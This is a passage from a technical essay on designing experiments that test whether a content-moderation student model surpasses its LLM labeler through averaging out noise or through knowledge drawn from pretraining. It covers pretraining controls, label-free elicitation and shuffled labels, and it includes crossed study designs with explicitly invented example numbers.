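A cleaner experiment would train two copies of DistilBERT, one starting from its published weights and the other from random weights, on the same labels with the same class weights. The copy with random weights will probably need more training and a different learning rate, so the developer should tune each copy separately, using held-out labels from the labeler rather than gold labels. Training each copy several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

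Nobody seems to have published this comparison for harm labels. *NoiseBench* (2024) includes one for finding the names of people and organizations in text. It trained two copies of DistilBERT on labels from crowd workers, one with pretraining and one without. Even the copy without pretraining began to fit the wrong labels, and a large gap opened between its scores on clean and noisy labels.

If only the pretrained copy beats the labeler, elicitation may look like the obvious explanation. But pretraining also helps a student average out random errors. The developer can separate the two effects by also training both copies on gold labels and on gold labels with random flips at the labeler's error rates. With a labeler that is wrong on 9% of items, the students' errors might be:

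| Training labels | Pretrained | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4% | 9% |
| Gold with random flips | 5% | 13% |
| The labeler's | 7% | 18% |

The pretrained student has a lower error rate than the labeler, while the other student has twice the labeler's error. The two students differ by 11 points. They still differ by 5 points when trained on gold labels, so that part of the gap reflects general skill at the task. The random flips add 1 point to the pretrained student's error and 4 to the other's, so better averaging accounts for 3 more points. Replacing the flips with the labeler's real mistakes adds another 2 points for the pretrained student and 5 for the other, and only this last 3-point difference could come from elicitation.

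Image experiments suggest that the averaging effect can be large. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021), classifiers pretrained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than randomly initialized ones as simulated annotators made more mistakes. This held for photographs of cats and dogs and for CIFAR-10. On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue scans, pretraining didn't improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that what the models learned from ImageNet was little help with tissue scans.

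*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) obtained large gains on CIFAR-10 by pretraining without labels. Its method trains a network to recognize when two altered images are copies of the same picture, so it learns which pictures are alike. This pretraining continued to help as the share of wrong labels grew, while ImageNet pretraining offered little or no advantage over starting from random weights. A student can therefore gain a lot from pretraining that never taught it the categories.

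Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones handled noisy data worse than models based on word counts and older neural networks. One possible reason is that a pretrained model can also learn the pattern in a labeler's mistakes more easily. If the pretrained copy of DistilBERT fails to beat the labeler, it may have had the right concept and still copied the labeler's mistakes.

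### Taking harmful text out of pretraining

Starting a student from random weights removes everything it knew, including grammar. A more precise test would be to pretrain one copy on ordinary text and another on the same text with harmful material filtered out. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran most of this test with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each document in C4, a large collection of web text, with an automatic toxicity detector, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained a new model on the rest. They then fine-tuned every model on the same labeled examples of hateful and offensive language.

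The strictest filter kept 61% of the text. The scores on four tests, with and without it, were:

| Test | All of C4 | Toxic text removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.4 | −1.8 |
| Toxigen | 91.1 | 90.2 | −0.9 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 82.1 | −6.9 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 75.6 | −8.6 |

Two models pretrained on all of C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on these tests, so only the drops on DynaHate are clearly larger than chance could explain. DynaHate's examples are adversarial, so they are where a student would most need to know more than the obvious signs of hate.

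Having less text does not alone explain the drops. A filter that kept only text resembling Wikipedia and books removed more than half of C4, yet raised the score on DynaHate's fourth round from 83.5 to 86.6. Removing the least toxic 8% of documents also raised it, from 84.2 to 85.7. On the Pile, a more varied collection that includes books and code, the strictest toxicity filter lowered the score by only 2.8 points.

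Fine-tuning on the same labels therefore didn't make up for what the filtered model had missed in pretraining. But those labels came from established datasets, not from a weaker labeler, so the experiment measures how good a student can become rather than whether it rejects its labeler's mistakes. The strictest filter also lowered the average score on question-answering tasks unrelated to toxicity by 2.7%, so it removed some general ability. A developer who repeats the experiment with a labeler's verdicts should include an unrelated task to measure that side effect.

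Filtering may also leave much of the concept intact. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained probes on many parts of each model to detect toxic text. Probes on the model trained without 4chan posts, which had been trained on almost no toxic text, were on average only 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points less accurate than probes on the model trained with the most.

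Filtering probably works better for harms that require specific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text about biological threats durably removed that knowledge from language models, and contrasts this with earlier attempts to prevent toxic behavior by filtering. A filtered student might be a good test for a category like weapons, where recognizing harm can depend on knowing what a substance does, but a poor test for insults.

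Pretraining a small student takes a manageable amount of compute. Each of Li and colleagues' pretraining runs took less than 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, and DistilBERT is far smaller than their models.

### Prompting and probing the base model

A developer who can't pretrain a new model can instead test what the student's base model knows before it is trained on the labeler's verdicts. The most useful test items are again those that the labeler gets wrong even when its verdict is decided by a vote over many runs.

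**Prompting.** The simplest way is to ask the base model whether a message is harmful and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. This is zero-shot prompting; few-shot prompting puts a few labeled examples first. The prompt should be short, because a detailed policy would give the base model information that the student never received in training. Prompting suits models that continue a text, like Qwen, better than models like DistilBERT, which were pretrained to fill in missing words.

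A model's poor score when prompted is weak evidence about what training could draw out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of the language model OLMo that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems when prompted. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

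Small details of the prompt also matter. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that earlier experiments had used prompts ending in a space. Llama models usually treat the space as part of the next word, so when the prompt "The capital of France is" ended in a space, the model continued with a number of kilometers instead of "Paris". Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% at predicting an author's gender from a blog post, compared with about 65% in the earlier study. They suspect the prompt format explains part of the difference.

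The developer freezes the base model, trains a linear probe on a few gold labels, and scores the probe on the items where the vote is wrong. This test doesn't depend on the wording of a question or on the model's ability to answer it. Mao and colleagues describe a long-running objection: because the probe trains on correct answers, it may have learned the task from them instead of revealing what the model knew.

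Using few labels makes that less likely. Li and colleagues trained each toxicity probe on about 7,200 labeled texts, which is enough to learn much about toxicity from scratch. With 50 or 100 labels, a probe can do well only if harm is already prominent in the model's activations. The developer should also train the same probe on a randomly initialized copy of the model, and a word-count classifier on the same labels. If either matches the probe on the pretrained model, the result doesn't show that the model learned about harm during pretraining.

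A good result from prompting or probing shows that the knowledge was available, but not that the student used it. The developer can look for evidence that it did by checking whether the student corrects the same mistakes as the prompted model or the probe. Burns and colleagues' experiments showed that a poor result from a probe is also inconclusive.

### Labels from the student's own base model

Another test removes the labeler altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned base models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high score:

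score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each item's label from all the other items and their labels. If a model has a concept of harm, it can more easily predict the label "harmful" for a veiled threat when given open threats and scams with that label. The contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "reply A is better than reply B" and "reply B is better than reply A". The number α sets how much weight mutual predictability gets.

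The search starts with about eight randomly labeled items. At each step, it picks an item, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other items' labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason this might work: labels that predict each other well are the simplest ones according to what the model learned in pretraining.

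Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama models on labels from GPT-4o, taking the most common of ten answers for each item. The resulting accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | Gold labels | GPT-4o's voted labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which author is male? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
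| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 (one person's label per item) | 65.2 | 68.0 |

The Llama models learned more from their own labels than from GPT-4o's on every task, even though a vote of ten would have removed most of GPT-4o's run-to-run noise. A base model can therefore have a better concept than it would learn from a strong labeler's verdicts. These results don't show that a student trained on GPT-4o's labels would beat GPT-4o, because Wen and colleagues don't report GPT-4o's accuracy.

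Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply good at ignoring wrong labels. They randomly flipped gold labels until the set was only as accurate as the model's own labels, then put each set into the model's prompt as examples. The model's own labels worked substantially better. This seems to contradict Burns and colleagues, whose students did better with random flips than with a weaker model's real mistakes. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues used the model's own mistakes. They suspect that a model's own labels fit its understanding of the task, so it can follow them consistently even where they are wrong.

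To test a moderation student, the developer would run this method on unlabeled platform content and score the resulting model against gold labels. If the self-taught model beats the labeler, pretraining alone was enough to do so, and training on the labeler's output may have done little more than specify the task for the student. The method needs a base model that can learn from examples in its prompt, so it is unsuitable for DistilBERT.

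A failure would be hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues designed a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining suggests that preference. The method would probably fail in the same way on a platform's unusual rules. The search can also go wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the helpful-and-harmless task and saw label accuracy rise to about 75%, then fall to about 46% before the method had labeled all 256 items. They also found that on the true-or-false task, the list of contradictions may reveal some correct answers, so the 90.9% could be too high.

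A model may also apply the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used several label-free methods to find sexually explicit comments on news articles. Nearly all produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. A test for one category of harm should therefore also check the labels against gold labels for neighboring categories.

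A further difficulty is that most platform content is harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested whether these methods could rank malicious computer commands above safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on them reached an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The best result, 0.87, came from a probe trained on an unrelated easy task with correct labels. A developer would need a more balanced set of items before concluding that the base model has no concept of harm.

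### How many labels the student needs

The developer can also train the same student on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and all of the labeler's labels, and plot its accuracy against the number. With a labeler that is right on 85% of items, two students might end up equally accurate by different routes:

| Number of labels | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 84% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
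| Student B | 62% | 78% | 86% | 89% |

Student A looks more like a case of elicitation. Suppose the platform's content falls into 500 equally common kinds, such as jokes about spoilers or requests for phishing emails. With 100 labels, at least 400 kinds have no label, so a student that has to learn each kind separately can't average out the labeler's errors. With 10,000 labels, each kind has about 20, which is enough to remove most random errors. A student that beats the labeler with only 1,000 labels, or about two per kind, must be treating many kinds of content alike.

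Pretraining may help the student learn from fewer labels without giving it a better concept of harm than the labeler's. If the student only groups texts more broadly, it can average labels over larger groups and will need fewer of them. The learning curve could also flatten early because the content is repetitive. Spam written from five templates, for example, takes very few labels to learn, even without pretraining. The developer should therefore draw the same curve for the randomly initialized copy. If both copies level off early, the task is easy and the shape of the curve can't show what pretraining contributed.

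The closest evidence comes from Shrivastava and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama models on the math and the helpful-and-harmless tasks. They started with 2,000 to 3,000 correct labels, and increasing that number more than tenfold raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. When the labels came from the model's own predictions, larger sets usually gave no gain, and otherwise a smaller one. If labels only draw out what a model already knows, accuracy should stay flat as more are added, because further labels from the same model contain nothing new. But the gains from correct labels show that even a large pretrained model can keep learning from them well past the first few thousand. A moderation student's accuracy could therefore keep rising with more labels even if elicitation produced its early lead.

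If 5% of the items are harmful, a random training set of 100 will contain about five harmful ones, and the result will depend heavily on which five. It is better to draw equal numbers of items that the labeler flagged and passed, repeat the draw perhaps ten times, and compare all the students at the same false-positive rate on benign items. Each student should also train until it stops improving at predicting the labeler's labels on held-out items. Otherwise, the student with the smallest training set may do badly only because it trained for too few steps.

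A separate accuracy curve is also worth plotting for the items that the labeler's vote gets wrong. A student that only averages should get worse on these items as the number of labels grows, because the labeler's wrong answer becomes easier to learn. A student whose prior knowledge is being elicited should do well on them early and may then get worse for the same reason. If accuracy on them rises steadily with more labels, the student is probably learning a second clue from the labels.

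### Shuffled labels

Some students, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B in Cruz Filho and colleagues' study, write their verdict as text. Before fine-tuning, they may score badly because they answer in a full paragraph or continue the user's message. Fine-tuning trains them to give a verdict in the right form, which can raise their scores even if they learn nothing about harm from the labels.

To measure this effect, the developer shuffles the labels among the training items and trains the same student on them. Shuffling preserves the format and the share of items labeled harmful but breaks the link between each label and its text. Suppose the base model scores 60% when prompted, 70% after training on shuffled labels and 88% after training on the real ones. Then 10 points of the 28-point gain come from learning the format and how often to flag. Training a third student on shuffled labels with equal numbers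 of harmful and harmless would help separate the effect of the format from that of the flagging rate.

Training on shuffled labels can't teach a model which messages are harmful, so a student that can tell harmful messages from harmless ones after such training could already do so before it. The control therefore also tests prior knowledge, but only in one direction. A student that fails may still have had the knowledge, because long training on shuffled labels will teach it to ignore the text, so it is best to keep the run short and check the student often.

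Random labels can also help in a prompt. When Shrivastava and colleagues put one randomly labeled example before the question on the helpful-and-harmless task, accuracy was significantly higher than with no example and within one percentage point of the accuracy with correct labels. For math solutions, accuracy was about 61% with randomly labeled examples and about 68% with correctly labeled ones. Correct labels gave the model useful information for judging math but almost none for judging replies, where it only needed to see what an answer looked like.

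Uninformative training has produced even larger gains in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of math problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

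Two findings make the Qwen result less impressive. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that the chat template, a fixed frame of text around each question, had considerably lowered the Qwen model's starting score. Much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the template and returning to about the score it had without one.

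But memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues saw gains on newly generated problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after the model had begun training on higher-quality, more task-focused text. Over 16 runs each, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average with one set of answers and 13.7 with another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. What a model has learned before training affects how much it gains, even when the training signal contains no information about right answers.

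In another experiment, they replaced the math questions with random fragments of text and found that the instruction to solve a math problem was enough for training to improve the model's math. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the instruction stayed in the prompt, but remained between 14.5% and 23% when it was removed.

These gains may not carry over to moderation. Random rewards reinforce answers that the model generated itself, and some of those are good. Shuffled labels train the student to give verdicts that it might otherwise have correctly avoided. A student like DistilBERT, whose output layer starts from random weights, also has no output format to learn except how often to flag. After training on shuffled labels, it should rank harmful and harmless items no better than chance. If it does much better, the developer should look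 for a mistake in the test, such as using gold labels to pick the best of many saved versions.

### Retraining the labeler, and chat-tuned students

A developer can't rule out elicitation by fine-tuning the labeler on its own verdicts. The student and the labeler would have identical pretraining, but fine-tuning may still bring out knowledge that prompting didn't, even with labels the model wrote itself, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Any gain therefore wouldn't have to come from averaging out random errors.

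Shrivastava and colleagues used a simpler method that worked nearly as well on two tasks as training on correct labels. They took a base model's zero-shot answers, changed those that contradicted each other, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Removing contradictions corrects some scattered mistakes, as denoising would, but fine-tuning on the corrected answers may also have drawn out knowledge that the original prompt did not. The two causes are hard to separate because the final score doesn't measure how much each step contributed.

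It would also be inconclusive if the retrained labeler didn't improve. A model can probably reproduce its own labeling patterns more easily than another model can, so it may copy mistakes that a different student would have averaged out.

Starting the student from a chat model creates another problem. Cruz Filho and colleagues used a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that had already been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests and often to refuse harmful ones. The examples for that tuning may have come from people or another language model, and may reflect their judgments about harm. If such a student beats its moderation labeler, it may be combining the judgments of two labelers. Prompting and probing would correctly show that the student knew about harm before moderation training, but that knowledge may not have come from pretraining.

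Using the version of the model released before instruction tuning reduces this problem. DistilBERT, released in 2019, avoids it almost entirely because its pretraining text is older than today's chatbots. Newer base models leave some doubt because developers increasingly finish pretraining with selected, task-focused text like that used for Mao and colleagues' later checkpoint. If a developer has released earlier checkpoints, as OLMo's has, researchers can train a student from each and see whether students start to outperform the labeler before or after that text is added.

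## Combining the tests in one study

Pretraining may change how a labeler's mistakes affect a student model, so varying only the labels or only the student can miss part of the explanation. A crossed study varies both and trains each student model on each set of labels.

Yao and colleagues varied the student's pretraining by using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, spanning all of pretraining. On each, they trained a linear classifier to pick the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, using labels from models in the same families with about a billion parameters. The earliest checkpoints, such as Pythia's first 15, failed to beat their labeler, but later ones did. Only the linear classifier was trained, so an early checkpoint couldn't learn better features from the labels. The labeler also stayed the same throughout, so we can't tell whether pretraining helped the students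 average out random errors or reject systematic ones.

Cruz Filho and colleagues changed the labels, but they varied one factor at a time, used a single random seed, and tested only a student model without pretraining.

### Six combinations

The study needs three sets of labels for the same training items:

- the labeler's original verdicts, one per item
- the majority vote of many verdicts per item, across several prompt wordings
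- gold labels with random flips, at the rates at which the labeler misses harm and raises false alarms

The study trains two copies of the same model on each set, one starting from its pretrained weights and the other from random weights. With five seeds per combination, that makes 30 training runs. The random flips require gold labels for the whole training set, so a public dataset is the practical choice. The study compares all the students on the same 5,000 gold-labeled test items, at the same benign false-positive rate.

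Several fine-tuning seeds are necessary because results can vary a lot between runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances in accuracy over five seeds from 0.07 on one language task to 18.22 on another, or standard deviations of about 0.3 and 4.3 percentage points. Differences between fine-tuning seeds also don't measure the effect of luck in pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten pretraining runs, and found that a run's original score didn't predict how well its weights or its data order would do in other combinations. Repeating the main comparison with a second base model is therefore worthwhile.

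To check whether 5,000 test items are enough, a developer can use the formula for paired comparisons in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level:

items needed = 7.85 × (share of items on which the models disagree − gap²) / gap²

If two students disagree on 3% of items, 5,000 items are enough to detect a gap of about 0.7 points, but detecting a gap of 0.5 points would take about 9,400. Kotawala warns against taking the sample size from a calculator for unpaired tests and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models. With three of the five tools he checked, this gives about half the number of items required.

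### Two invented outcomes with the same headline

The numbers in these two outcomes are invented. In both, the labeler is wrong on 9.0% of the test items, and the pretrained student, trained on the original labels, is wrong on 5.5%.

| | Denoising case | Elicitation case |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's mistakes | 450 (9.0%) | 450 (9.0%) |
| Vote's mistakes | 250 (5.0%) | 250 (5.0%) |
| Pretrained student's mistakes | 275 (5.5%) | 275 (5.5%) |
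| Randomly initialized student's mistakes | 300 (6.0%) | 500 (10.0%) |
| Vote's mistakes that the pretrained student corrects | 25 | 150 |
| Vote's mistakes that the randomly initialized student corrects | 20 | 40 |
| Pretrained student's error with only 500 labels | 12.0% | 6.0% |

The vote makes 25 fewer mistakes than the pretrained student in both cases, so asking only whether the student beats the vote wouldn't tell them apart. The item-by-item count does:

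student's lead = mistakes the vote removes + vote's mistakes the student corrects − student's new mistakes

The student's error total is 200 + 25 − 50 = 175 items in the denoising case and 200 + 150 − 175 = 175 in the elicitation case. The second student avoids most of the labeler's systematic errors, but it makes so many mistakes of its own that its total is no lower than the first student's.

In the denoising case, averaging over similar items is probably enough to explain the student's 25 corrections, because the copy without pretraining makes 20. The corrections may still look like a little elicitation, since the student disagrees with the vote on 10% of the items the vote gets wrong and on only 1% of the rest. In the elicitation case, the pretrained student corrects 110 more items than the copy without pretraining, and it has almost reached its final score after 500 labels.

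### Computing the effects and their interaction

The full study would add the students trained on the other two sets of labels. Their errors, also invented, might be:

| Training labels | Denoising, pretrained | Denoising, random start | Elicitation, pretrained | Elicitation, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Voted | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| Randomly corrupted | 1.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

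The effect of pretraining is the random-start student's error minus the pretrained student's error. On the original labels, this effect is 0.5 points in the denoising case and 4.5 points in the elicitation case.

The effect of the labeler's consistent mistakes is a student's error with the original labels minus its error with the randomly corrupted labels. In the denoising case, this effect is 4.0 points for both students. In the elicitation case, it is 1.5 points for the pretrained student and 4.5 points for the other student.

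The interaction is the difference between those last two numbers:

interaction = (10.0 − 5.5) − (5.5 − 4.0) = 3.0 points

In the denoising case, the interaction is (6.0 − 2.0) − (5.5 − 1.5) = 0. An interaction of 3.0 means pretraining helps 3 points more against the labeler's real mistakes than against random flips, which is what elicitation predicts. The remaining 1.5 points of the pretraining effect also appear with random flips, so elicitation doesn't explain them.

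Repeating the calculation with the voted labels shows that, in the elicitation case, voting lowers the random-start student's error by 1.0 point and the pretrained student's by only 0.3.

The interaction is less certain than either effect because it combines four scores. If a student's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.22, and the interaction has a standard error of 0.45. An interaction below about 0.9 points could therefore be due to chance. Resampling the test items as well as the seeds would include the uncertainty from the test set.

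### Why the two changes probably interact

If a pretrained student already ignores most random errors in the labels, a vote has few left to remove. A student without pretraining may ignore fewer of them, so it may benefit from the vote as well as from training.

Pretraining may also help much more with some errors than with others. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on news articles with incorrect labels. On English news, accuracy fell by only about 10% when 70% of the labels were deliberately made wrong at random. On Hausa news, where the labels came from keyword lists and about half were wrong, it fell by up to 35%. BERT learned correct labels before the randomly wrong ones, but it learned the keyword lists' mistakes almost as readily as their correct labels. The comparison is imperfect because the Hausa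 dataset had about 2,000 training texts and the English one 108,000, but it suggests that a student's success with random errors is weak evidence of how it will handle a labeler's real mistakes.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, ran a real crossed experiment with images. They randomly corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and trained networks with and without pretraining, and with and without a correction method that used trusted labels for 5% of the data. The test errors, averaged over all levels of corruption, were:

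| | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 28.7% | 14.0% |
| Pretraining | 15.9% | 7.2% |

Pretraining alone removed 12.8 points of error and correction alone removed 14.7. Together they removed 21.5 points, 6.0 fewer than the sum. The networks without pretraining trained for 100 passes through the data and the pretrained ones for 10, so some of this difference could come from the training schedule.

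### Reporting a split

When changes interact, each one's percentage share depends on the order of counting. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, pretraining gets 60% of the credit for the 21.5 points if it is counted first (12.8 points) and 32% if it is counted second (6.8 points). *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out, for financial forecasts, that every order gives a split that adds up exactly to the total.

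A common solution is to average over all the orders, which gives the Shapley value. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, shows that this divides each interaction equally among the factors involved. It would assign 9.8 points (46%) to pretraining and 11.7 points (54%) to correction. The equal division is a convention, so it doesn't show that either factor caused half of the interaction.

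Shares can also exceed 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested another correction method on CIFAR-100. It lowered the error by 2.8 points without pretraining but raised it by 3.7 points with pretraining. If pretraining is counted first, its share of the total improvement is 129%.

Even the size of an interaction depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. Pretraining cut the CIFAR-10 error by 45% without correction and by 49% with it, so the interaction almost disappears on the ratio scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that neither scale indicates a particular mechanism and advises reporting joint effects alongside separate ones.

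For a moderation student, the developer should therefore publish the error for every combination, the two separate effects, and the interaction in percentage points with its interval. If both explanations contribute, item counts are clearer than shares. In the elicitation case, the developer could report that a vote removes 200 of the labeler's 450 mistakes, and that the student corrects 150 of the remaining 250 but makes 175 new ones. The student then makes 175 fewer mistakes than the labeler. Saying that elicitation accounts for 86% of that lead (150 out of 175) would be misleading, because by the same arithmetic voting accounts for another 114%.

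### If the full study is too expensive

Most developers don't need all 30 runs to decide what to do. Before any of these steps, they should make sure the lead survives a fair comparison with the labeler. The costs below assume that they already have the 5,000 gold-labeled test items and one trained student:

| Step | New gold labels | New training runs | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect 15 verdicts per test item and compare the vote with the student | None | None | The student matches the vote and corrects almost none of its mistakes: denoising is enough |
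| 2. Train a randomly initialized copy on the original labels | None | 1, then 4 more if the result is close | It scores within about a point of the pretrained student: the lead doesn't need pretraining |
| 3. Train both copies on 500 labels, with ten random draws | None | 20 very short ones | Only the pretrained copy nears its final score, and it corrected many of the vote's mistakes: treat it as elicitation |
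| 4. Train both copies on voted labels | None | 10 | Neither copy improves: don't pay for more votes |
| 5. Train both copies on randomly corrupted gold labels | The whole training set, unless it is public | 10, or 20 on a new dataset | The interaction is clear, or too small to affect the decision |

A developer without gold labels can start with the items where the student and the vote disagree. There are 75 of these in the denoising case and 325 in the elicitation case.

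Step 1 takes around six hours at about 3.4 prompts per second, the speed of Cruz Filho and colleagues' labeler. Collecting 15 verdicts for each of their 97,000 training prompts would take about five days.

Gold labels cost much more than a language model's labels. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) paid $974 for professionals to review 1,500 videos, watching at most a minute of each. The two compact language models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, cost $25 and $28. The reviewers were more accurate, with an F1 of 0.98 compared with 0.91 for the best models. At the reviewers' price per video, 5,000 gold labels would cost about $3,200 and 97,000 about $63,000. Short texts should be cheaper to label, but having three people label each item would triple the price.

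### What to do with the result

**If denoising explains the lead,** the developer should buy more labels from the same labeler for as long as the student keeps improving. Labeling new items is usually a better use of the budget than collecting repeated votes on old ones. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that when examples are cheap and annotators are good enough, labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples several times. In simulations, *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabeling became vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. A labeler with a 9% error rate is well below that threshold, so repeated votes make most sense when few new items are left to label.

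The developer can also save money by voting only on suspicious items, such as those where the student disagrees with its training label. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that targeted checks work better than random ones. It also treats repeated labels from one expert as equivalent to labels from several experts. That assumption holds for a language model's random errors but not for its systematic ones.

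More labels don't remove systematic errors either. The small chess model in *CHSM8* trained on 3.02 million sets of labels and still made factual errors about as often as its labeler. After a repair, a "clean" version contradicted the facts in only 0.5% of its labels.

If elicitation explains the lead, the developer should spend money on a better base model. In the elicitation case, all the labels after the first 500 lowered the student's error by only half a point, so the developer could train several base models on a few hundred labels each and keep the best.

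Another option is to continue pretraining the current base model on unlabeled text from the platform. *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning With Noisy Labels* (2022) found that this consistently helped text classifiers trained on noisy labels, while methods designed to handle the noise gave mixed results. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, pretraining helped more than extra trusted labels. A pretrained network with 5% trusted labels had an average error of 7.2%, while one without pretraining had an average error of 11.5% with 10% trusted labels.

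**If the labeler is consistently wrong about some kinds of items,** the developer should buy gold labels for those kinds, whichever explanation holds. The labels would probably help more in the denoising case, where the vote also makes 225 of the student's 275 mistakes, compared with 100 of 275 in the elicitation case.

A small number of well-chosen labels may be enough. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarizes work at Google in which 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 from crowd workers, and a model with 3.25 billion parameters then agreed with experts 55% to 65% better. The experts labeled cases near the boundary between two verdicts, where models do poorly. But a labeler that confidently passes home addresses may never mark them as borderline, so the developer should identify the kinds of items the vote gets wrong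 on the gold test set and search the platform for more of them to label.
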